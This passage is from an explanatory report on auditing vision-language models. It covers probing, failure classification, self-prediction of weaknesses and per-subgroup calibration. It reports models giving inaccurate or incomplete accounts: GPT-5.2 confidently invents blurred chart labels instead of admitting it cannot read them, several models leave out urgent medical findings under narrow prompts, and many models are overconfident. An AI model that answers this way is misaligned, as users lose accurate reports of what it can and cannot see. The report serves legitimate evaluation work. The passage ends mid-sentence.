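A successful probe shows that a simple calculation can recover the information from the embeddings, but not that the model uses it. The probe also has an advantage over the model because it was trained on labelled examples of the exact task. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the model may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

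A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason, for example by learning that pictures with overlapping circles contain less color. Testing the probe on new pictures with different sizes and colors helps rule this out. Shuffling the labels is another control. When Hong and Quan gave real images random labels, their probes fell to about 48% accuracy, the level expected from guessing.

Veikherman and colleagues allow for a probe's mistakes by calculating bounds. For LLaVA, their probe found no evidence for the right answer in 15.6% of the errors. But the probe may sometimes report evidence that isn't there. To estimate how often, the researchers added noise to the object in question and ran the probe again. Their published bound implies that it then found no evidence in about 69% of cases. They assume that it would do so at least as often when the evidence was truly absent, because a noisy object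 still provides some evidence. The true share of errors without evidence is therefore at most:

0.156 / 0.69 ≈ 0.225

Subtracting this from 1 gives the lower bound of 77.5% mentioned earlier. The bound depends on that assumption, which could fail if noise disrupts the probe in ways that a true lack of evidence would not.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether it can use the information. Veikherman and colleagues increased the models' attention to the part of the image containing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the other errors. The difference suggests that the probe detects something useful, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained.

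Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, reached the more negative conclusion that a signal for the right answer in a model's middle layers doesn't affect its final answer. In 68% to 91% of their errors on yes/no questions about whether an object was present, three open models favoured the right answer in at least one middle layer. Zhang took a question the model had got wrong, replaced a whole layer's internal state with the state from a question it had answered correctly, and ran the remaining layers. This corrected none of 50 errors for LLaVA-1.5-7B, none of 44 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and at most 1 of 50 for InternVL3-8B.

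This experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, because Zhang paired each question with one that had the opposite correct answer. If the model wrongly said no, the copied state came from a question where no was correct, so even a signal that strongly affected the output would leave the answer at no. The middle layers also may not have encoded the right answer. They favoured yes in 95% to 100% of cases where models wrongly said no, but favoured no in fewer than 5% of cases where models wrongly said yes. A bias towards yes regardless of the image would produce the same pattern.

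### Classifying the failures of current models

An auditor can't examine the internal layers of a closed commercial model, so large studies of these models classify errors from the answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* classified 8,573 failures this way. The benchmark's questions are about what a picture or video implies but doesn't show directly, such as whether a person could reach an object without moving. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of 25 models, at 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%. Elorian, a company that helped create the benchmark, gives examples in *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). In one, the chains between some horses and a plough were taut, but when asked whether the chains were bearing the plough's weight, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered on every attempt that they hung slack.

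Claude Opus 5 assigned a main cause to each model's failed first attempts, using the question, the reference answer and the model's answer.

| Type of cause | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 53% | Misidentifying an object or person, misreading which way something faces, misjudging size |
| Latent inference | 41% | Missing the decisive cue, misreading motion or someone's intentions |
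| Reasoning | 5% | Working out a line of sight or a consequence wrongly |

Perception and latent inference errors together make up 94% of the failures, but the study classifies only 53% of failures as perception errors. The largest single cause, missing the decisive cue, accounts for 21% of failures, and the study counts it as latent inference. Overlooking a visible cue is arguably a perception error, and moving these cases would raise the perception share to about 75%.

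The labels are also less certain than the percentages make them look. The labeller can't tell from the answer "they hang slack" whether the model misread the chains or guessed from how chains usually look. The study found that models failing the same question usually failed for the same reason, but the labeller saw the same question and reference answer each time, which could itself make the labels similar.

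The share for reasoning is low partly because the benchmark excludes questions that need calculations or specialist knowledge. In MMGist, by contrast, reasoning was the most common cause of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors. An auditor therefore can't assume that the mix of causes in a published benchmark applies to a warehouse or hospital.

Trying a remedy indicates the cause more directly. When some of the models ran as agents that could inspect the images with tools such as cropping and zooming, total failures fell from 944 to 759 across four combinations of model and agent software. Missed cues fell from 154 to 110 and misidentifications from 181 to 147, which suggests that many of these errors came from not inspecting the images closely enough. The agents sometimes did far more reasoning as well, so closer inspection may not explain the whole improvement. But errors in which a model mistook overlap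 in the picture for physical closeness hardly changed, from 102 to 101. Enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth, so a warehouse with this problem might need a second camera angle.

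## What a model can say about its own sight

An audit would take much less work if the model could identify its own weak subgroups, because the warehouse could ask the model which labels it misreads and check only those. Self-report is a model's description, in words, of its abilities, its perception or the limits of either. A model might predict which kinds of image will be hard, report that a particular image is unreadable, or mention a hazard nobody asked about. Models in the Stanford mirage study described images they had never received, which is a reason to test self-reports before relying on them.

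### Predicting which tasks will be hard

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked 27 open and 6 proprietary models to predict their own accuracy, then tested them on 12,855 questions from 19 benchmarks. The questions covered 13 kinds of visual task, such as counting, reading text and judging which of two objects is closer. For each kind, the prompt gave the task's name, a one-sentence definition and two example questions with images, and the model estimated what percentage of 100 new questions it would get right.

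The researchers scored the predictions on 11 of the 13 kinds. The 26 open models that kept to the answer format predicted 84% on average and scored 72%. Some of the strongest proprietary models underestimated their scores, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% overall and scored 87%, but some of its predictions for individual kinds were far off. Its lowest prediction was for finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%, one of its best results.

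To test whether models know which tasks are harder for them, the researchers compared seven kinds of task in pairs. Pairs with a larger accuracy gap counted more, and guessing would score 50%.

| Way of picking the harder of two kinds | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's two predicted accuracies | 52% |
| The model's direct choice between the two | 42% |
| The average accuracy of the other open models | 94% |

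No open model's predictions matched the average of the others. The order of the kinds in the prompt partly determined the direct choices, since 67% of them named the kind shown first. The 52% is also a somewhat low estimate. It came from one of five sets of example questions, and the other four gave 58% to 68%.

Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only proprietary model to beat the other models' average, by 85% to 70%, but it was right only 49% of the time when it had to choose directly. The main tests kept reasoning off or at its lowest setting. When Kim and Moon turned it on for two open models, Gemma-4-31B improved from 64% to 78% and Qwen3.8-27B from 21% to 56%. Reasoning may help, but two models are too few to tell how much.

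The researchers also asked the models to predict how their accuracy would change as images became harder. In one test, the number of objects rose from 1–3 to 21–50. Every open model underestimated its drop in accuracy, and 22 of the 27 predicted nearly the same accuracy for both ranges. Asking most models like these would not have alerted the warehouse to the problem with crowded photographs.

Of 25 open models, 23 predicted a larger drop in accuracy on blurred images than actually occurred. Many predicted accuracy near zero, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions can only fall to the level of guessing, so part of this error is about the test format rather than sight.

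The best proprietary models predicted their own drops in accuracy better than the open models did. Across blur, compression, noise and hidden areas, the open models' predictions were on average 15 points further from the true drop than an estimate based on the other models' average drop. Predictions by GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 2 and 3 points further off than that estimate. On counting, Claude Sonnet 5.5's predictions were clearly closer than the estimate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's were about as close. The average was a poor guide to these two models because they stayed far more accurate than the open models in crowded images.

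### Separating shared difficulty from a model's own weaknesses

Other models' scores predict so well because much of a task's difficulty is shared by all models. Kim and Moon found that the kind of task explained 44% of the variation in the open models' accuracy, and the models' overall accuracy explained 36%. The remaining 20% came mostly from individual models' strengths and weaknesses on particular kinds of task. A model's correct statement that mathematics is hard may reflect only the shared difficulty.

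A partial correlation isolates the rest:

1. Fit a straight line that estimates the model's accuracy on each kind of task from the other models' average. The distance from the line shows where the model is unusually strong or weak.
2. Fit a second line that estimates the model's predictions from the same average, and measure the distances from that line.
3. Correlate the two sets of distances.

A result of +1 would mean that the predictions follow the model's particular strengths exactly, and 0 would mean that they don't follow them at all. These are four of the 11 tasks for GLM-4.6V-Flash, with accuracies in percent:

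| Task | Actual accuracy | Estimate from line | Distance | Predicted accuracy | Estimate from line | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small details in large images | 76 | 68 | +8 | 82 | 86 | −4 |
| Reading text | 81 | 75 | +6 | 98 | 85 | +13 |
| Spatial relations | 88 | 92 | −4 | 80 | 83 | −3 |
| Visual mathematics | 52 | 57 | −5 | 82 | 88 | −6 |

The model correctly predicted that it would do unusually well at reading text and unusually poorly at mathematics. But it predicted a slightly poor result on small details, its greatest relative strength. The partial correlation over all 11 tasks is +0.33, but with so few tasks, leaving out text reading alone would change it to about −0.1.

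The average over the 26 open models was +0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28. As a control, the researchers replaced each model's predictions with those other models had made about themselves, and the average was −0.01. The interval for the difference between the two averages just includes zero. With the other sets of example questions, the models' own predictions averaged only +0.02 to +0.05, so there is only weak evidence that the predictions reflect any knowledge of particular weaknesses.

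### What past results taught the models

A model might predict its own accuracy better if its prompt included its past results. Kim and Moon added a record of up to 15 earlier questions, with the model's answers and whether each was right. With 15 questions of the same kind, the average error in predicted accuracy fell from 22 points to 12, though repeating the share of correct answers in the record would have given an error of about 9. When the record showed the answers without marking them right or wrong, the error fell only to 19, so the models could hardly identify their wrong answers from the answers alone. When Kim and Moon presented another model's record as the model's own, the predictions moved towards the other model's accuracy.

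The researchers also fine-tuned three models to predict their own accuracy, then tested them on types of tasks not used in training. For comparison, they trained each model on a different model's results.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-31B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimate before training | 15.6 points | 12.8 points | 14.8 points |
| Overestimate after training on its own results | 2.3 points | −0.9 points | 0.2 points |
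| Correct choices between two kinds, before | 48% | 57% | 50% |
| Correct choices after training on its own results | 53% | 48% | 68% |
| Correct choices after training on another model's results | 61% | 63% | 52% |

Training corrected the overall level, but it didn't reliably teach the models which tasks were hard for them. Two of the three models chose better after training on another model's results than after training on their own. Each training run covered only 21 to 25 kinds of task, so training on more kinds might teach them more.

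The predictions did become more useful for deciding which kinds of question to hand to a stronger system. On a scale where a random order scores 0 and the best possible order scores 1, training the three models on their own results raised their average score from 0.10 to 0.59, while training them on another model's results raised it to 0.49. Ordering the kinds of question by other models' average accuracy scored 0.84. An auditor deciding where to look first should therefore check similar models' scores on each kind of question before asking the model itself.

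### The signal in the answer probability

As a model writes each piece of an answer, it assigns a probability to that piece. The answer probability combines these into a typical value per piece:

answer probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If an answer has two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its answer probability is the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.6. Kim and Moon let the models answer questions without telling them whether they were right, averaged the answer probabilities for each kind of task, and calculated the partial correlation between these averages and accuracy as before.

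| | Prediction in words | Five questions per kind | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 open models, average | +0.12 | +0.26 | +0.36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | −0.45 | +0.16 | +0.49 |

With only five unlabelled questions per kind, the correlation was above zero for 23 of the 26 open models, and the 95% interval for the average was +0.18 to +0.34. Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions gave a correlation of −0.01, so the signal reflects the model and not just the questions. Answer length didn't explain the correlation either. Among 16 models, answer probability also correlated with how much a model's own accuracy fell at lower resolution (+0.23). When the researchers asked the open models right after each answer how likely it was to be correct, the correlation for their replies was only +0.13, so the models' answer probabilities carry information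 about their weaknesses that their stated confidence mostly leaves out.

Suppose the warehouse has 12 suspected subgroups but can get reference answers for only four. The auditor could run 20 photographs without reference answers from each subgroup through the model and average the answer probabilities, then do the same with a few other models. If the average for labels under film is unusually low for this model but not for the others, that subgroup should be among the first to get reference answers. Kim and Moon compared each model with other models' accuracy, so comparing it with other models' answer probabilities is untested. The method also requires answer probabilities, which only two of the six proprietary models returned.

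The signal is modest, since a correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in a model's particular strengths, which are themselves only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy. Ordering tasks for hand-off by answer probability scored 0.11 with five questions per kind and 0.22 with all the questions, far below the 0.84 from ordering them by other models' accuracy. Answer probability also beat the stated predictions for only 17 of the 26 open models. The study tested broad kinds of task, and nobody has shown that the signal works for subgroups as narrow as lot numbers under film. The auditor should use it to decide what to test first, but still label some photographs from subgroups where the probability is high, because a model can misread an input and still give its answer a high probability.

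### Admitting that a detail is unreadable

A model that can't predict its weaknesses could still be safe to use if it admitted when it couldn't read something. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using charts from scientific papers. In each of 228 charts, they blurred one label that the rest of the chart didn't reveal, then asked eight models about it without mentioning the blur. In one chart, the blurred label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the chart.

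GPT-5.2 acknowledged a problem in 8% of cases and gave a specific answer in 96%. These percentages overlap because a reply counted as both if the model described the label as blurred and then guessed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged the problem in 71% of cases, and none of the other six models exceeded 19%. The models' specific answers were right only 5% to 14% of the time.

Ordinary quality scores would not have revealed the 63-point gap between the two leading models on blurred labels. GPT-5.2 scored 91.6 out of 100 for describing clear charts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.2. Gemini also answered 81% of reasoning questions about clear charts correctly, so it wasn't calling everything unreadable. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the published comparison with human annotators covers its description scores but not its verdicts on blurred labels. Errors in those verdicts could change the exact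 percentages, but they probably don't explain the gap.

Oamen and colleagues conjecture that training models to be helpful pushes them to answer direct questions. GPT-5.2 fits this explanation: it acknowledged the blur more often when describing the whole chart (23%) than when asked about the label (8%). But Gemini acknowledged it less often in descriptions (59%) than in answers, and so did most of the weaker models. The two rates are also hard to compare, because a description can leave out the blurred label.

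Giving models an explicit option to say that an image is unclear can help them report when they can't see well enough to answer. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small open models to identify an object from four options. When a fifth option said the image was too unclear to decide, the models switched to it slightly before visibility fell to the point where their accuracy was halfway to guessing. The wording mattered for one model. When the extra option said only "I don't know", that model switched after visibility had fallen about 1.5 times further than the halfway point for accuracy.

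Fog affects the whole picture, so these results may not carry over to a single blurred label. In the tests by Lan and colleagues described earlier, Qwen3-VL-32B often chose "unknown" for noisy images but never when there was no image. An auditor can photograph the same labels clearly and through film, offer a "too unclear to read" option, and count how often the model chooses it in each condition. Without the clear photographs, a model that always chose this option would appear to detect when a label is unreadable.

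### Mentioning what nobody asked about

Even a model that reads an image correctly may leave out something important because the question was about something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, compares this to an experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. The inattentional gap is how much less often a model reports something when given a narrow task than when asked openly. It includes only cases the model reported when asked openly, which excludes things it never detected.

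This study presented medical emergencies in written scenarios, not images. Each of 64 radiology scenarios described a lung nodule and an urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, the models mentioned the urgent one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. All four omitted it every time when told to report only the nodule, but they were following the prompt. The work-up results are stronger evidence of a problem because that request didn't forbid the models to mention other findings.

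Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc on chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. Neither GPT model ever mentioned the star while counting, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 50% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54%. When asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial, the four models reported it in 79% to 96% of cases. That wording can also lead to false reports. GPT-4o claimed to see an artificial object in 36% of images that had none. But all four models did much better than chance at telling images with an added object from those without one, so while counting they had left out objects they could detect.

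The image test used only 12 source pictures, including two pairs of duplicates and two pictures that weren't X-rays. Removing these didn't change the direction of the results. Language models judged all the responses. The study shows that models omit conspicuous objects from their answers about images, but because the test object was a star rather than a sign of disease, it doesn't show how often they omit a visible medical emergency.

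A model can still report an urgent finding when given a narrow task. In a further test on 24 written scenarios with such a task, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the urgent finding in 83% to 96% of cases. It did so 96% of the time even when the prompt forbade mentioning any other finding and said that doing so would count as failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the urgent finding at most 9% of the time, and GPT-5 never did, though for the work-up request only 9 of the 24 scenarios gave GPT-5 responses that could be compared with its open ones.

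A second model can also catch what the first leaves out. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each narrow report from GPT-4o mini, along with the original scenario, and asked it to flag any missing critical findings. Claude recovered all 24 missing findings and raised a false alarm in 3 of the 24 scenarios that had no emergency. With images, this would work only if the second model could detect the hazard.

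A model asked to count drums in the warehouse might not mention that one is leaking. An auditor can check for this by asking separately for the count and for any hazards in the same photographs, then comparing which hazards each answer mentions. If the model reports the leak only when asked about hazards, routinely asking that question might help, but a sharper camera won't.

### Why self-report fails

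Models may have little information about their own strengths until they start working on a question. Kim and Moon trained linear probes on the internal activations of three models, taken just before the models would have stated their predictions. The probes found no information about a model's particular strengths across kinds of task, but they had only about 23 kinds to learn from and could have missed a weak signal. Together with the results for answer probability, this suggests that the information appears mainly while a model is solving the problem, but the study doesn't prove it.

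Models may also fail to apply general information about AI models to themselves. When the prompt was about "a typical vision-language model", the answers picked the task that was harder for the tested model in 59% of pairs, compared with 52% when the prompt was about the model itself. Changing the example questions had a similar effect, so this is weak evidence.

Another explanation is that models confuse what is in the image with what is only in their own processing. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding the internal pattern for a concept, such as "pizza", while a model was running. They told the model that they might inject a "thought" separate from the image, then asked what it saw and whether it had detected a thought. Of six models, only Gemma-3-27B reliably identified injected concepts, and it did so in 35% of trials with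 a plain gray image. When the image showed an unrelated object, the rate fell to 3%.

When the researchers injected the concept where Gemma handles image information, it often reported seeing the object and almost never reported an injection. The same method made it mention an absent object in 87% of captions for 108 real photographs. When they injected the concept while Gemma was writing its reply, removing the prompt's sentence that separated thoughts from the image raised the share of trials in which Gemma claimed to see the object from 23% to 65%. These experiments show that a model can report seeing something that comes entirely from its internal state. They don't show that ordinary misreadings arise this way, because nobody injects concepts into a model in normal use.

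Researchers have also studied more generally whether text-only models can introspect. *Looking Inward* (2024) defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from the training data alone, and reports evidence for it in leading models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also concludes that such models have privileged access to their own tendencies. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel are more sceptical. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), they argue that a self-report shows introspection only if the model couldn't have worked it out from the input. They found that simple classifiers given only the input could match models' apparent knowledge of their own internal states.

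The same objection applies to an attempt to make a VLM state its answer probability in words. Kim and Moon trained Qwen3.5-9B to state its accuracy after seeing five of its earlier answers, without being told which were right. On degraded images, its statements matched its particular weaknesses better when it was trained on its own results than when it was trained on other models' results. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about as well when trained to predict Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from the same answers, so the statements may not have required special access to Qwen3.5-9B's own processing.

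Singh and colleagues also found that four open models often reported that their internal states had been tampered with when only the prompt had changed. They concluded that the models were probably noticing something unusual rather than inspecting those states. A VLM that calls an image unclear may likewise be reacting to unusual pixels rather than judging whether it can answer the question. This would fit Qwen3-VL-32B's different responses to noise and missing images, but no study has tested the explanation directly.

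## Checking confidence subgroup by subgroup

A model that can't name its weak subgroups may still give lower confidence to the answers it gets wrong. The warehouse could then accept the confident answers and have a person check the rest. It could measure confidence by the answer probability or by stated confidence, the probability of being right that the model gives in words for one answer. Neither measure helps if it stays high on the subgroup where the model fails, and a check over all the answers together can miss that.

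### Calibration error

Calibration means agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Software sorts all N answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. For each bin *b*, n_b is the number of answers, accuracy_b is the share that are right, and confidence_b is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 50 answers and gets 40 right, then gives 60% to another 50 and gets 35 right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 10 points in each bin, so the ECE is 10 points, even though overall average confidence and accuracy are both 75%.

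Opposite errors can still cancel out within a bin. Suppose the warehouse's model assigns 80% confidence to every label it reads, and a tenth of the labels are creased.

| | Share of labels | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat labels | 90% | 80% | 85% | −5 points |
| Creased labels | 10% | 80% | 35% | +45 points |
| All labels | 100% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

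All the answers fall into one bin, where accuracy is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35%, or 80%. The overall ECE is zero, but the model is 45 points overconfident on creased labels.

Calculating the ECE for each subgroup reveals this, as long as the subgroups aren't defined by the right answer. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 13,077 yes/no judgements about common ground between two people in a dialogue. In one condition, the ECE was 18.5 points overall, 6.1 where the right answer was yes, and 52.4 where it was no. This gap doesn't by itself show that the model is badly miscalibrated on the second subgroup, because even a calibrated model would show a gap like it. If a model answers yes with 80% confidence to 100 similar questions and is right on 80, it is 20 points underconfident on the 80 whose answer is yes and 80 points overconfident on the other 20. An auditor should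 define subgroups by properties of the input, which the warehouse can also check before it knows the answer.

Small subgroups can look miscalibrated by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of the five answers in a bin, the bin's accuracy will still differ from 80% by about 13 points on average. With few examples, it is safer to put all the subgroup's answers in one bin, compare their average confidence with their accuracy, and report an uncertainty interval.

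A low ECE also doesn't show that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The warehouse's model gives 80% confidence for every answer, so no threshold would send its errors to a person and let its correct answers through. AUROC measures this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 1 means confidence separates them perfectly, and 0.5, the warehouse model's score, means confidence is no better than guessing.

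### Correcting each subgroup

Correcting every confidence by the same rule can worsen calibration on a subgroup where it is already poor. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B on photographs of food. On clear images, the model stated about 90% confidence and was right 99% of the time. Ferdous corrected this underconfidence with temperature scaling, a formula that makes all confidences more or less extreme. Fitted on clear images, the correction raised a stated 90% to about 99% and cut the ECE on those images from 9.0 points to 0.2. On very dark images, where accuracy was only 22%, the same correction raised the ECE from 65.0 points to 75.6.

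Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires confidence to match accuracy within every subgroup on a list, even if the subgroups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) measures the error for a subgroup *g* by squaring the gap at each confidence level *v* and weighting it by how common that level is:

error(g) = Σ_v P(v | g) × (accuracy in g at level v − v)²

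In the example above, this error is 0.45² ≈ 0.20 for the creased labels and 0.05² = 0.0025 for the flat ones. A model is approximately multicalibrated if the error is small for every subgroup on the list.

An auditor can move confidence towards this standard with a loop:

1. List the subgroups, including "all inputs", and set the largest acceptable gap.
2. Sort labelled examples by subgroup and confidence level, and calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy in each cell with enough examples.
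3. Find the largest gap. If it is acceptable, stop.
4. Change the confidence of every input in that cell to match its accuracy.
5. Recalculate all the gaps, because the change may have affected overlapping subgroups, and return to step 3.

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 examples with known answers, and the model reported 80% confidence on each. The list of subgroups contains all labels, creased labels (the model read 35 of 100 correctly) and labels in dark photographs (120 of 200). Fifty of the creased labels are in dark photographs, and the model read 10 of those correctly. The largest acceptable gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 percentage points.

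| Round | Largest gap | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Creased labels at 80%: 35 of 100 right | Lower to 35% |
| 2 | Dark photographs at 35%: 10 of 50 right | Lower to 20% |
| 3 | Creased labels still at 35%: 25 of 50 right | Raise to 50% |

After the first correction, confidence is right on average for creased labels, but too high for those in dark photographs and too low for the others. After round 3, the largest gap is 7 points, for flat labels in dark photographs, so the loop stops. The auditor should then test the corrected confidences on fresh examples, since the loop may have fitted chance variation in small cells.

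The size of the subgroup can distort the search for the largest gap. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) runs a similar search for the largest error among combinations of subgroup and bin. It warns that if errors are weighted by how common each combination is, a rare but badly calibrated one can look fine. With this weighting, the 45-point error for creased labels in the first example counts the same as the 5-point error for flat labels (0.10 × 45 = 0.90 × 5). The paper therefore also reports the worst ECE of any subgroup, calculated within that subgroup.

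The correction lowers the confidence attached to readings of creased labels, but doesn't make those readings more accurate. It works only if software can recognise a creased label when the photograph arrives. It also covers only the subgroups on the list. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) makes this objection and proposes looking for further groups in the model's own representations of the data. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need a list of protected groups and that Meta uses in hundreds of models. But if neither the recorded features nor the model's embeddings distinguish creased labels from flat ones, no correction can treat them differently.

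Multicalibration seems to be largely untried on VLMs. The 2026 work on language models predicts how reliable an answer is from the prompt, the written reasoning and the response, using groups such as medical questions. The same approach could work for a VLM if the groups included image conditions, but it would need testing.

### How well VLMs are calibrated

VLMs have been overconfident for as long as researchers have measured their stated confidence. *Overconfidence is Key* (Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, 2024) found this for GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision on difficult images and counting tasks. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) asked models 3,500 questions about the exact name of something in a picture, such as a bird species or a landmark. Gemini 3 Pro was right 47.4% of the time but gave at least 95% confidence in over 85% of cases. If its accuracy was similar when it had to state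 its confidence, at least 44% of those very confident answers were wrong.

Gemini 3 Pro had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 44.0 points. Kimi K2.5, which comes from the company that built the benchmark, had the best ECE at 37.9, and Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct had the worst at 69.0. GPT-5.1's ECE was 42.3, slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro's, although GPT-5.1 was right only about half as often. GPT-5.1 was the only model that gave low confidence to a distinct set of answers.

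These figures overstate the problem in ordinary use, because Zhou and colleagues removed questions that all five of their screening models answered correctly and reduced the number of other easy ones. Harder questions can raise ECE even if a model's stated confidence stays the same. For example, a model that always states 95% has an ECE of 15 points if it is right 80% of the time and 48 points if it is right 47% of the time. The errors are also mostly failures to recognise rare things, not misreadings of unclear images. Human reviewers checked the hardest questions to confirm that the pictures were clear.

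Zhou and colleagues report calibration only for the whole benchmark, and the overall ECE probably hides differences between subjects. Gemini 3 Pro scored 59.4 on sport and 44.7 on places, on a measure close to accuracy for this model. If its confidence was about the same for both, it was about 15 points more overconfident about places.

Some newer models do better on text. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which contains no images, found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types and that two models had better calibration scores than the human tester. But newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 VLMs on six datasets and found that larger ones estimated their uncertainty better. All of them did worse on mathematics and reasoning than on other subjects, so an auditor should check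 those separately.

How well a model abstains when unsure also depends on the subject of the image. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that simply telling models to abstain when unsure made them much more reliable on everyday photographs. It did not do so on specialised images of galaxies, because the models lacked the knowledge to judge their own uncertainty. They suggest checking how much a model's captions for an image vary, which can predict, without labelled data, whether abstention will work.

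### Stated confidence and answer probability on poor images

Answer probability usually detects errors better than stated confidence. *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025) found this for three VLMs on three datasets. It also found that consistency, meaning how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, was more reliable than stated confidence. Consistency is useful for closed models that don't return probabilities.

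Ferdous compared stated confidence with answer probability on 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers. The photographs were clear or had one of six problems, such as blur or glare, at three strengths. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. The AUROC was mostly near 0.5 for stated confidence and usually above 0.9 for answer probability.

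Some of these results rest on very few mistakes. The model made one mistake on 100 clear photographs, so the AUROC of 0.92 for answer probability means only that this mistake had a lower probability than 92% of the right answers. Three of the four conditions that Ferdous singles out as statistically robust had an accuracy at or near 99%. Strong motion blur provides better evidence because the model made seven mistakes. AUROC was 0.57 for stated confidence and 0.96 for answer probability, and their 95% intervals did not overlap. SmolVLM, the other model in the study, rarely stated a confidence, and its answer probability was a weaker signal.

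Neither signal worked on very dark photographs. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its stated confidence fell by only 3 points and its answer probability by 6. The AUROC for answer probability dropped to 0.62, with an interval that included 0.5. Ferdous concludes that a system that may receive such images needs a separate image-quality check before the model runs.

Fauzan and Surya found the same pattern in their fog tests. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B on 300 photographs, with four possible answers to each question. The last column shows the model's confidence when prompted to give a low number if the image was unclear.

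| Visibility | Accuracy | Stated confidence | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 99% | 95% | 98% |
| 62.5 m | 98% | 95% | 96% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 93% | 93% |
| 7.8 m | 36% | 89% | 92% |
| 1.95 m | 22% | 90% | 96% |

In the thickest fog, the instruction made the model more confident. Answer probability was no better there, and on the full set of 1,000 photographs its AUROC for this model fell from 0.98 at 62.5 metres of visibility to 0.53 at 1.95 metres. For three of the five models, answers with a probability of at least 0.9 were right only 45% to 50% of the time when visibility was 15.6 metres or less. SmolVLM2 was the exception. Its answer probability fell along with its accuracy, but was also too low on fairly clear images.

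The question format matters too. In thick fog, most of the models answered no to nearly every yes-or-no question about the marked object, such as whether it was a bicycle, with answer probabilities close to 1. They were right on every question whose answer was no and wrong on the rest. They rarely chose the "too unclear" option on these questions, though they used it often when asked to identify objects. An auditor who tested only one format would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

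A standard test might not have revealed any of this. Many robustness studies use ImageNet-C, a set of artificial image corruptions with strengths from 1 to 5. Fauzan and Surya estimate that its fog corresponds to visibility of 110 metres at strength 1 and 55 metres at strength 5, and no strength of fog lowered any model's accuracy by more than 5 points. The visibility figures, unlike the accuracy figures, depend on software's estimates of how far away objects were. An auditor testing an image condition should include at least one level severe enough to make accuracy collapse, because confidence is most likely to mislead there.

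### Separate confidence in seeing and reasoning

A single confidence figure doesn't show whether a model doubts its reading of the image or its reasoning. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to state the two separately. The model describes the image and gives a visual confidence, then reasons towards an answer and gives a reasoning confidence. The harmonic mean combines them:

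overall confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning)

If the visual confidence is 0.4 and the reasoning confidence is 0.9, the overall confidence is 0.55, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.65. The lower number counts for more, which suits tasks where either a visual mistake or a reasoning mistake can make the answer wrong.

Training rewards the model for right answers and for accurate confidence. Apart from the weights on its three parts, the reward is:

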